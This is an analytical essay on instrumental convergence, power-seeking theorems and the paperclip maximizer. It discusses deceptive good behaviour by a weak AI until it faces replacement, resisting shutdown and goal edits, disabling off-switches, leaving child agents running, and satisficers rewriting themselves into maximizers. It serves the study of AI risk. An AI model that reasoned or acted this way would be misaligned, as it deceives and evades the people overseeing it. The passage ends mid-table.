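Suppose the AI doesn't discount the future, faces no risk and can grow forever. Waiting until year 11 to make paperclips is then better than waiting until year 10, and waiting until year 12 is better still. An AI that always waited another year would never make a single clip, which is the worst possible result. For every plan that ends in paperclips there is a better one that ends later, so no plan is best, and the definition of a maximizer doesn't determine what the AI would do. A person who could name any number and receive that many dollars would have the same problem. The AI could avoid waiting forever by committing to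 a date, although any date it chose would be arbitrary.

Physical limits probably prevent the puzzle from arising in this pure form. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space an AI can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After t years of expansion at light speed, that volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t per year. With a 1 percent yearly risk of losing everything, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 300 years. Even with no risk, the accelerating expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the supply of matter is finite. An AI with good information would eventually start making clips, but possibly not for a very long time.

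### Trade and seizure

Fast growth gives the AI a reason to get resources early. Omohundro adds that whoever gets them first can keep others from using them. He lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to acquire what others own, and a paperclip maximizer would choose among these by how many paperclips each would produce.

Let W be the number of clips the AI expects to make if it seizes what it wants and succeeds, F the number if it tries and fails, C the number it loses through the conflict itself, and B the number if it goes on buying. With a chance of success p, seizure is better when

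pW + (1 − p)F − C > B

At first sight, this suggests that even a weak AI would take reckless risks. Suppose W is 10^27 clips, which would take about half the Earth's iron, and an AI that only ever traded would make 10^15. If failure leaves the AI with nothing and the conflict uses up few resources, seizure yields more clips in expectation than trade whenever p is above one in a trillion.

But an AI that trades now can still attack later. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of success today and would have a 50 percent chance after ten years of quiet growth. Attacking now would yield 10^25 clips on average, and waiting would yield 5 × 10^26. So it would wait, and meanwhile it would buy its steel, pay its bills and obey its owners. This good behaviour would be poor evidence that its goal was harmless. But if it learned that its owners meant to replace it next month, it would gain nothing by waiting,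 and the 1 percent gamble could become the better choice. A weak AI with an open-ended goal may therefore behave well for years, but only while it expects good behaviour to serve that goal.

Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall have argued that intelligent machines would become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI would cooperate with people while that was the easiest way to get resources from them. They think it is reasonable to assume cooperation would be easiest only if the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

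Weaker parties can sometimes defend themselves by making an attack take more resources. Self-Aware Systems (2009), the company under whose name Omohundro published his 2008 paper, described how rivals could make their structures so complicated that others would waste resources trying to understand them. If some problems are much easier to set than to solve, as most computer scientists believe, this defence might let weaker parties survive alongside stronger ones. It is much less clear whether humans could use it against an AI that understood their bodies and cities better than they did.

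*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), by the economist Henry Thompson, gives the most detailed argument that an AI with a trivial goal could show restraint. Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and needs human-owned zinc to make paperclips. If humans can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI acts lawfully despite its dangerous goal and trades for the zinc.

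Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish. If there are several such AIs, people can move their production to one that takes less, so each has a reason to limit what it takes. If there is only one, people have nowhere to go, but an AI that takes everything this year leaves them with little reason to produce next year. It can instead tax them, taking a moderate amount every year. Let S be what the AI gets from taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T its yearly tax. The discount factor δ is the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. The AI prefers to tax when

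δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the AI taxes people if δ is at least about 0.74. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough because it has backups and no natural lifespan. Even an AI that gets only one chance to take zinc cannot take zinc that people have not yet made. If people produce only what they need to live, a reasonably patient AI may pay them in advance to produce more. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot credibly threaten to punish the AI, they cannot escape, and the AI is short-sighted.

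He shows that misaligned goals and great power do not by themselves guarantee a massacre. However, he assumes that T is larger than s, meaning that people left to work are worth more to the AI than whatever it could get after taking everything from them. If the AI could get 40 a year by putting its own machines on the land, then s = 40, and a tax of 30 would be the worse choice however patient the AI was. The model also leaves out reinvestment. If the AI can turn stolen zinc into factories that build more factories, a patient AI gains more from an early theft than an impatient one does, so patience can favour seizure.

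Thompson answers the point about machines with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. The AI's computing power might be so valuable for designing spacecraft that it would do better to let people make the zinc. That seems plausible while advanced machines are scarce, but less so once the AI can build simple machines that need less land and energy than a human worker. Comparative advantage shows that human work would be worth something, but not that it would be worth the resources needed to keep people alive.

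Even when the argument works, the result may be grim. Thompson calls the AI that taxes a "rational autocrat", and he grants that the same reasoning covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy slaves produce more. He also mentions the economist Joshua Gans's argument that a paperclip maximizer may refrain from seizing everything because it could not be sure of controlling the other AIs it gave the job to. Thompson sets this aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control them.

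### Whether a world of paperclips would be barren

In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun also takes up the problem of control. He agrees that a paperclip maximizer would be a catastrophe for humans, but he suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". It would need new ways to extract metal, missions to other planets and a great deal of science, and perhaps play and art to sustain creative thought. Its machines might form partnerships and communities, and wonder whether they could make iron from lighter elements.

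He compares this with evolution, which selected only for reproduction and yet produced music and friendship. The comparison is suggestive, but the humans that evolution produced want many things besides multiplying, and often choose to have few children or none. A paperclip maximizer, by definition, has making paperclips as its only final goal. It would keep art going while art led to more clips, and would have a reason to drop it once a more efficient method of invention was available.

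The richest world Arun describes depends on the AI losing control. If no central authority enforces the goal, machines that devote fewer resources to paperclips and more to copying themselves will spread, and paperclip production may survive only as a leftover behavior. Even with a central controller, he expects some machines to go rogue, much as cells become cancerous. He may well be right about any very large population of self-copying machines. But such a world would be rich because the maximizer had failed, and Omohundro's argument implies that a capable one would work hard to prevent that failure.

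Much of what Arun describes could happen during the building period even if the maximizer stays in control, since exploration and engineering might go on for a very long time before mass production begins. But once the AI's laboratories and spacecraft could no longer bring in more material than they contained, it would turn them into paperclips too. Whether the building period would have any value depends partly on whether the machines have experiences, which Arun leaves open.

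None of this richness would require humans, and Arun writes that they might no longer exist. Machines could do the mining, the science and any art that helped. People could take part only while their work produced more clips than the AI could make with their land and energy, or while removing them would reduce the total number of clips.

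## How many goals make gaining power useful

The argument that an AI would seek ever more resources started from the open-ended goal of making paperclips. For an AI with that goal, the argument doesn't depend on what other AIs might want. Theorems about typical goals matter for judging how widely the worry applies. If only a few strange goals made power useful, developers could avoid them, but if nearly all goals did, an AI with an unknown goal would probably have a use for power.

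Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that gaining power would be useful for most goals, as it is for making paperclips. Other researchers have since tried to prove this, and several philosophers have replied that the proofs establish much less than one would need to argue that AI would cause a catastrophe.

### Counting goals by shuffling them

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to work out how many goals make gaining power useful. It models the world as a finite list of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to a new state, and receives a reward that depends on the state. A goal in this model is a list of rewards, one for each state.

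Suppose an AI runs a factory and its owners are about to switch it off. If it lets them, it stays off forever, but if it locks the door, it can settle permanently into one of three states: making paperclips, making staples or standing idle. Assume it cares only about its long-run average reward, and give the four end states any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, each representing a different goal. The 9 goes to "off" in 6 of them and to one of the other three states in 18, so locking the door is best for three quarters of these goals.

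The same count holds for any four different numbers. This lets Turner and colleagues talk about "most" goals without first deciding how likely each goal is. They take a goal, list all the goals that result from shuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many favour each option. Their general theorem is weaker than the three quarters in this example. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They apply the idea to the video game Pac-Man, where one wrong turn ends the game and survival leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most ways of rewarding those outcomes favour staying alive, though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

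They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, E averages over goals, and γ is the discount factor per step. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the AI gets only that state's reward. Behind the locked door the AI can pick the best of three rewards, and the highest of three random numbers averages 3/4.

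The option that gives an AI more power is usually the one that more goals favor, but not always. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals with a lot to gain can raise it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. The AI's patience also matters, because an AI with γ = 0 cares only about the next state and gains nothing extra from the three options behind the door.

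The proofs cover agents that always act optimally in a finite world whose state they can see in full. Applying the proofs also requires knowing which end states each choice leaves open. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold for less perfect agents but did not prove it, and they make no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale.

Every shuffled goal also counts equally, though the paper acknowledges that some may be likelier in practice. Developers do not choose an AI's goal by shuffling rewards. If they train the factory AI to let its owners switch it off, and the training works, its goal is one of the 6 that favour "off", and the other 18 are irrelevant to what it will do.

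Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises two other results. Turner and Tadepalli covered many ways of making decisions besides optimal choice, provided that somebody can redirect the agent to another goal by changing its settings. Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that this last result is a theoretical argument, not an experiment.

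### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random desires, and asks what would follow. He represents her desires by assigning a number to every way the world could be. He draws each number independently from a symmetric distribution, with the same average for every world.

He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

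People sometimes argue that a superintelligence could get resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this argument assumes something about what the superintelligence desires. He seems only partly right. A more capable agent needs less time and material to get the same resources, whatever it wants, although it may mind using that time and material more than a human would.

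For a single decision between two acts, Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, he finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it tends to lie near the middle, while a certain outcome is more often very good or very bad. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and each of two others is a coin flip between two further outcomes. If the strengths of Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the certain outcome is her favourite about 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without the bias.

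One-off decisions are a poor test of whether power is useful, because power helps with later choices and a one-off decision has none. Gallow also considers sequences of decisions and finds two more biases. Sia tends to preserve her present desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

Gallow's bias towards later choices is much the same thing as the votes for the locked door. Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues over whether keeping choices open amounts to seeking power. Locking the door in the factory does both, but in other cases an AI could do one without the other. Gallow suggests that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. How often keeping choices open and seeking power coincide depends on which decisions an AI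 faces, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those.

Clark answers him without using random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, a shutdown before the agent has finished leaves the goal less fully achieved, so the goal itself gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, as it did for the paperclip maximizer. Clark concedes that the argument doesn't show how strong this incentive is, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do. A milk-fetching AI has some reason to avoid a shutdown on the way to the shop, but the reason could be far too weak to justify fighting anybody.

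### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow's second bias supports Bostrom's claim that an agent would protect its goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to do this, because of what they call the timing problem. On their account, an agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. Someone who gives up wanting to be a pianist and stops practising hasn't failed in this way, because they no longer have the goal. Likewise, an AI that drops its paperclip goal at noon took the means to that goal while it had it, and rationality doesn't require it to make paperclips afterwards.

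In the forum discussion *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter called this a debate over words. The commenter fears AIs that want something in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not one calls it a goal. Another objection in the same discussion is that AIs may judge all future states by the values they have now. In symbols, such an agent maximizes

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

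where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is the agent's value function at the start. The subscript stays at 0 for every later state, so just before noon this agent would reject an edit to its goal, for the reason Bostrom gave.

A paperclip maximizer with utility U(n) = n values clips made after its goal is edited as much as clips made before, so the timing problem doesn't make it any more willing to accept the edit. The timing problem is a better objection to the broad claim that rationality alone would lead any agent to guard its goals, because a rational agent could have no preference about what its later self pursues. People would then need to know something about how an AI values the future before they could predict that it would resist correction.

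### Thorstad on useful and catastrophic power

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an argument for catastrophe needs the claim that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". It is not enough that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue some power. For example, he writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

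Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Both examples apply to AIs with several goals, not to a pure paperclip maximizer, which has no other goal to hold it back. The theorems were supposed to settle whether the worry extends to AIs with several goals.

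Thorstad first considers the informal argument that developers will build misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs would seize power. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that it outweighs everything people care about. He accepts that training sometimes produces unintended goals, but he finds no example of one nearly that extreme.

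He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify what people find acceptable, but weak evidence about what an AI would do. As the orthogonality thesis allows, an AI could understand human morality perfectly and still have a different goal. Better evidence would come from studying which goals training selects and how AI systems behave when they can act.

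Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as wanting to disempower humanity. An AI might resist shutdown because it wants to save whales, for example. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad is right that they did not prove the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity.

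His "Dreamland" objection supposes that engineers replace the factory AI's off state with Dreamland, a set of ten harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. It can move freely among them but can never leave. The AI could now settle in any of 13 states. If each has a different reward, the best state is in Dreamland for 10 out of every 13 goals made by shuffling those rewards, or about 77 percent. If the counting method is a good guide to behaviour, most AIs would count sheep forever, and developers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. If instead the AI would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its choices, and it was also a poor guide when there was only one off state.

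The second possibility seems much more likely, and it makes the theorem less useful for making predictions. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to care which sheep it is counting. It would avoid both Dreamland and the off switch because neither makes paperclips. The conclusion about shutdown still holds for this AI, but it now depends on what the goal is about rather than on how many states there are.

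Thorstad adds that shuffled goals have little to do with how an agent acquired its actual goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have ended up with. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

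How well this applies to AI depends on how reliably training teaches roughly the right values. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need "far less than perfect" moral learning to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. The comparison will not reassure anyone who doubts that such learning would shape the AI's goals. If nobody knew anything about an AI's goal, shuffling would be a reasonable way to express that ignorance.

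### When Tarsney expects power-seeking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers the case where we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, partly in answer to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. The agent moves through a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, but Tarsney does not assume that rewards add up over time. He treats the agent's utility function as random. By this he means that no outcome is favored in advance, every utility function is possible, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

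He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Each describes how a random agent chooses between a situation with more of something, such as power, and one with less. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose more as less, strict if it is more likely to choose more, and absolute if it chooses more with probability 1.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One range can be larger than another in several senses, which give different results.

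| How situation A compares with situation B | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers a copy of B's range with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| A extends such a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

The first result has exceptions because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries. In the second case, the agent can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it benefits whatever its goal is. It would therefore take at least a small risk to gain this second kind of power. Money, energy and computing power come close to this kind if they help with every goal. Staying alive usually counts as gaining power too, if a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

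Few real choices fit these patterns, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power could predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. One lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it give one outcome a 25 percent probability, three times that of each of the others.

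Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule one out or raise the probability of one to 0.25, with the rest equally likely in both cases. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 should rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 should boost the good one, which gives it 0.25 instead of about 0.11. Neither option is more powerful for both agents. A paperclip maximizer resembles the second agent, because most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the best one.

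The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer would prefer another situation to it, and power that comes close is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects that most expected-utility maximizers with a good chance of getting near-absolute power would be tempted to seek it. Those that already expect to do very well, or that would lose too much by trying, would not be tempted. In a world with many strong parties, where nobody can hope for such control and the attempt is risky, he thinks the theorems may predict relatively little.

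Power in Tarsney's sense need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way. This partly fills the gap that Thorstad found, since an AI with an alien goal would want different things from people. But a theorem about random agents can't settle which values real AIs will have. Tarsney doesn't claim that their goals will be random, and he allows that they may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power or make their power harmless.

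### Any goal, pursued to the extreme

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate the still broader hypothesis that virtually any goal specification would lead to human extinction if an agent, typical or not, pursued it to the extreme. This is an "Extinction-level" version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They do not say whether they believe the hypothesis, and they limit it to arbitrarily powerful optimization, which may never be achievable.

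The argument has four steps. First, people cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. The second and third steps extend the reasoning about the paperclip maximizer to any imperfect goal. Such a goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, and enough disruption kills people. Fourth, restrictions on the agent fail if it is powerful enough.

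To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a human to act for it, build a second robot without that order, rub out the chalk, or find some trick its makers never thought of.

Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test this argument. It can't have a button labelled "harm", because that would assume away the difficulty of defining harm. Its agents must be able to take apart nearly everything, and human extinction must be a possible result. It must include at least one of the robot's means of escape. Its designers must at least have tried to make it resemble reality, and experts must be able to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. The four-state factory doesn't meet these requirements because it contains no humans who could die.

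Each of the other requirements makes the model more complicated, but the last calls for a model simple enough to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that a rigorous theoretical test may be extremely difficult. Experiments are also difficult, because nobody should test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false, and even indirect tests may require the powerful AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues see some hope in splitting the question into smaller parts that simpler models could handle.

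The difficulty of testing the hypothesis is not evidence for it. The theorems support the second of the four steps most, but their proofs don't show how strong the agent's reasons would be. Gallow's milk errand also looks like a counterexample, since the quickest way to deliver a quart of milk is to buy one. A defender could reply that an agent pursuing even this goal to the extreme would want to make the delivery as certain as physically possible, which might take much more than a trip to the shop.

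## Whether a fixed quantity would satisfy the agent

People who hear the paperclip story often suggest giving the AI a fixed number of paperclips to make. One million paperclips take about a tonne of steel, which the world's steelworks produce in a sixtieth of a second. An AI that wanted only that many would seem to have no reason to take over a planet's resources.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom did not think a fixed target was safe. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Even when it has apparently made them, it can't be certain it has succeeded, because it may have hallucinated the clips or have false memories of making them. More work might reduce that doubt, so the AI may always expect more utility from continuing, and from building more infrastructure to do so, than from stopping.

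### The arithmetic of rechecking

Let the AI's utility be 1 if it has met the target and 0 if it hasn't. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has met the target. Suppose the chance of an error is 1 in 1,000 when it finishes, and falls tenfold each time it rechecks its work and repairs any mistake it finds.

| Recheck | Chance of error afterwards | Gain in expected utility | Gain after a cost of 0.00001 |
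|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.00089 |
| Second | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00008 |
| Third | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | −0.000001 |

If effort carries no penalty, every recheck is worth doing. The hundredth adds only 9 × 10^−103 to expected utility, but a maximizer with nothing else to do will still perform it. If each recheck carries a penalty of 0.00001, the AI stops after two, because the penalty for the third would be slightly larger than the gain.

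If an AI's goal were to make exactly one million paperclips, recounting them would help only if it could correct any error it found. If the target were "at least one million", it could also make spares. But neither spares nor repeated counts would help much if the AI doubted its own cameras or memory, since one fault there could affect every clip and every count. To check further, it would have to build different instruments and better understand how it might be wrong. It would have no reason to continue if it became sure that no further check could help, but Bostrom's argument assumes that it never becomes sure.

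Extra counting is harmless in itself. The worry is that the AI would seize other people's resources to do it. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million doubt left, and taking over the world's computers would reduce this to one in a billion. If the attempt fails, people will shut the AI down and melt the clips, leaving it with a utility of 0. With a chance of failure q, seizure is better when

(1 − q)(1 − 10^−9) > 1 − 10^−6

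This requires q to be below about one in a million. By contrast, the open-ended paperclip maximizer that had to choose between trade and seizure needed only a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. A fixed quantity therefore makes an AI far more cautious as long as people can hurt it, but offers much less protection against an AI so powerful that it could hardly fail.

The caution also depends on the AI having something to lose. If its goal is only that a million clips have been made at some time, people can't undo its success by melting them. An AI that has probably finished could then attempt a takeover at almost no risk to its goal. A target of a million clips every year avoids this, because the AI would lose its future production if the takeover failed. That loss would normally outweigh the benefit of removing a tiny doubt about this year's count.

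Deadlines help in a different way. If the AI has to make a million clips by midnight, nothing it does after midnight can change the result, although it might not be certain that midnight has passed. Gallow's example of delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible has no deadline. After handing over the carton, the AI could still check that it had delivered milk, since a late delivery would be better than none. Even a firm deadline doesn't ensure that the AI will switch itself off. Once nothing it does can affect its goal, all its actions have the same expected utility, and the definition of a maximizer doesn't determine which one it will take.

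### What a cost of effort has to cover

The AI stopped because its utility function included a penalty of 0.00001. Without that penalty, the steel or electricity used for checking would not have stopped it, because the AI has no other use for those resources once it has made its clips.

Rechecking also tends to take fewer resources as technology improves. If the resources for the first recheck were worth 0.00001 to the AI, and those for each later recheck were worth a tenth as much as the last, the gain would always be ninety times the value of the resources used, and the AI would never stop. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI whose goal concerned only a small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to plan better and to fortify that region. Because those resources would keep getting easier to acquire, it might go on acquiring them indefinitely,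 even with steeply diminishing returns.

A fixed penalty per unit of effort has to suit the task. If making the clips took 200,000 units of effort at a penalty of 0.00001 each, the total penalty would be 2. An AI whose highest possible score was 1 would do nothing.

The outcome also depends on whose effort counts. Suppose the programmers penalize the AI only for its own work, and building a machine that rechecks forever takes no more work than a single recheck. If the AI does two rechecks itself, its expected utility is 1 − 0.00001 − 0.00002 = 0.99997. If it builds the machine, its expected utility is nearly 0.99999. So the AI builds the machine and stops, but the machine keeps rechecking without limit.

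The penalty therefore has to cover the actions of machines the AI builds, copies it makes of itself and people it hires or persuades. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader suggested limiting the energy the AI could use or the matter it could move, counting all activity under its control. Another wanted to limit how many computing steps it could take and how large an area it could affect, and would let it act when it was 89 to 95 percent certain.

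These limits would cover a machine that the AI plainly directs, but it is harder to say whether the AI "controls" a factory it designed and then sold, or a person who adopted one of its ideas. If the penalty leaves these out, the AI can use them to avoid it. But if the penalty covers the whole world's energy use, the AI can reduce it by switching off other people's power stations. Impact penalties, which are based on an AI's effects on the world, are an attempt to find a better rule.

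### The cauldron, the strawberries and the coffee

Soares took his example, which he gave in a talk at Google published in 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, from the Disney film *Fantasia*. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water. In his version, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It estimates the expected score of each action it considers and takes one of the best it finds.

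The score doesn't reward extra water, but Yudkowsky points out in *AI Alignment*, a set of slides with the same example, that a 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9 percent chance. The broom therefore fetches more pails in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. It can't settle what "full" means by counting more carefully, so it has to allow for different meanings. Soares says that maximizing expected utility makes the goal open-ended. Strictly speaking, the goal is bounded because the score can't exceed 1, but the effort the broom will put into it has no limit.

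Soares also lists some things that Mickey cares about but left out, including −10 if the workshop floods and −1,000,000 if somebody dies. A pail that raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth 0.0009 to the broom. If the broom also lost 10 for a flood, the pail would be worth fetching only if it raised the chance of a flood by less than 0.009 percentage points, so the broom would probably stop soon. However, a broom with a flood penalty could still do harm that Mickey forgot to list, and Soares ends his own list with "a whole lot more".

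The talk describes two more ways a limited task can lead to unlimited work. A system with a modest overall goal might contain a subprocess that maximizes something else, such as efficient use of memory. A broom required to suspend itself when Mickey presses a button might technically do so but leave a "child agent" to keep filling the cauldron, much like the machine that rechecks forever.

Yudkowsky's strawberry task, described in the conversation *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), is much harder to carry out. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell for cell, but not necessarily molecule for molecule. He chose this task because it is clearly physically possible but would force the AI to invent advanced biotechnology. An AI capable of that might find it convenient to build other superintelligences, prevent people from shutting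 it down, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries to make success more certain. He thinks getting the strawberries without destroying the universe is at least 90 percent of the problem of making advanced AI safe.

Soares's version of the task, in *A central AI alignment problem*, also requires that the AI then do nothing else. He says that copying the cells would show that the AI is capable, making strawberries instead of something else would show that people can direct it, and doing nothing afterwards would show that it accepts limits or shares a delicate human idea of inaction.

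The last requirement, that the AI stop, is a strange thing to ask of a good AI. One that cared about people would probably want to use its biotechnology to treat diseases, so a failure to stop wouldn't prove that its goals were bad. Inaction is also hard to state as a goal. If the AI's utility depended on its never acting again, it might first make sure that nobody could ever switch it back on. The task is still useful as a counterexample to the claim that a small goal needs only small means, because identical strawberries, unlike paperclips, can't be bought.

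A fixed quantity gives the task an end but doesn't limit the means an agent may use to reach it. *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the example of a robot that must fetch coffee. The robot reasons that it can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it disables its off-switch and uses a Taser on all the other customers in Starbucks. This danger arises before the robot has finished, when it has no success to recheck.

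The robot's reason to disable its off switch depends on how likely interference is. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of fetching the coffee by at most 0.001. Almost any other concern, such as not alarming its owner, would outweigh that gain, but a robot with no other concern would still disable the switch. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell observes that people who ask somebody to fetch coffee do not mean that it is that person's only mission in life, or that it should be done "at all costs". He proposes making the robot uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them switch it off.

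### Agents that accept "good enough"

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any action it judges good enough. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people decide this way, using rules of thumb to find an adequate answer and then moving on. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* concluded that everybody should forget about paperclip maximizers, since sensible designers would build machines that satisfice too.

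Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It meets this target once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten clips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no reason to count them again, which removes the rechecking problem.

But many plans meet the target, from buying a box of ten paperclips to turning the Earth into paperclips. One commenter pointed out that even an absurd gamble could pass, since a plan with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 clips has an expected yield of 10, although it will almost certainly produce none. The commenter would cap the utility of each outcome at 9 before taking the average, which gives the gamble a value of only 9 × 10^−100. However, an agent that maximizes this capped average is a maximizer with a bounded goal, so it would go back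 to rechecking. An agent that accepted any plan with a capped average of at least 8.9 would avoid both problems, but it could still choose to convert the Earth.

Armstrong mainly argues that a satisficer able to change its own code might turn itself into a maximizer. A satisficer sometimes takes an action with lower expected utility than the one a maximizer would take. If some complicated strategy would meet its target, the satisficer could become a maximizer and carry out the strategy in that form. If rewriting itself is easy, this may be the simplest adequate plan it can find.

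Several readers objected that a satisficer already on course to meet its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not be enough to meet it. A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 clips, who goes on a game show where she tosses a coin and gets 8 clips if she loses. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. Sally would accept the 9 as a satisficer, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. She would expect 9 if she became a maximizer, because she would then hold out for the 10, so she rewrites herself as one.

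The example works only because Sally makes each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 clips and would not need to rewrite herself, though in that game she would behave exactly like a maximizer. Other readers argued that the threshold should be inside the utility function, so that clips beyond it would be worth nothing to her. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded goal. His argument shows that becoming a maximizer can be one of the plans a satisficer finds acceptable, which is enough to make satisficers unsafe without further rules. It does not show that satisficers in general prefer to become maximizers, so the title of his post overstates the result.

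One reply is that the easiest adequate plan is usually modest. One commenter suggested that a satisficer would avoid trying to take over the world, because that would provoke opposition, and would instead make small requests that people were likely to grant. To test this reply, suppose the satisficer wants ten paperclips and always picks the adequate plan that takes the least effort of its own.

| Plan | Its own effort | Chance of success | Good enough at 99 percent? | Good enough at 99.9999 percent? |
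|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one box | 1 | 99.5 percent | Yes | No |
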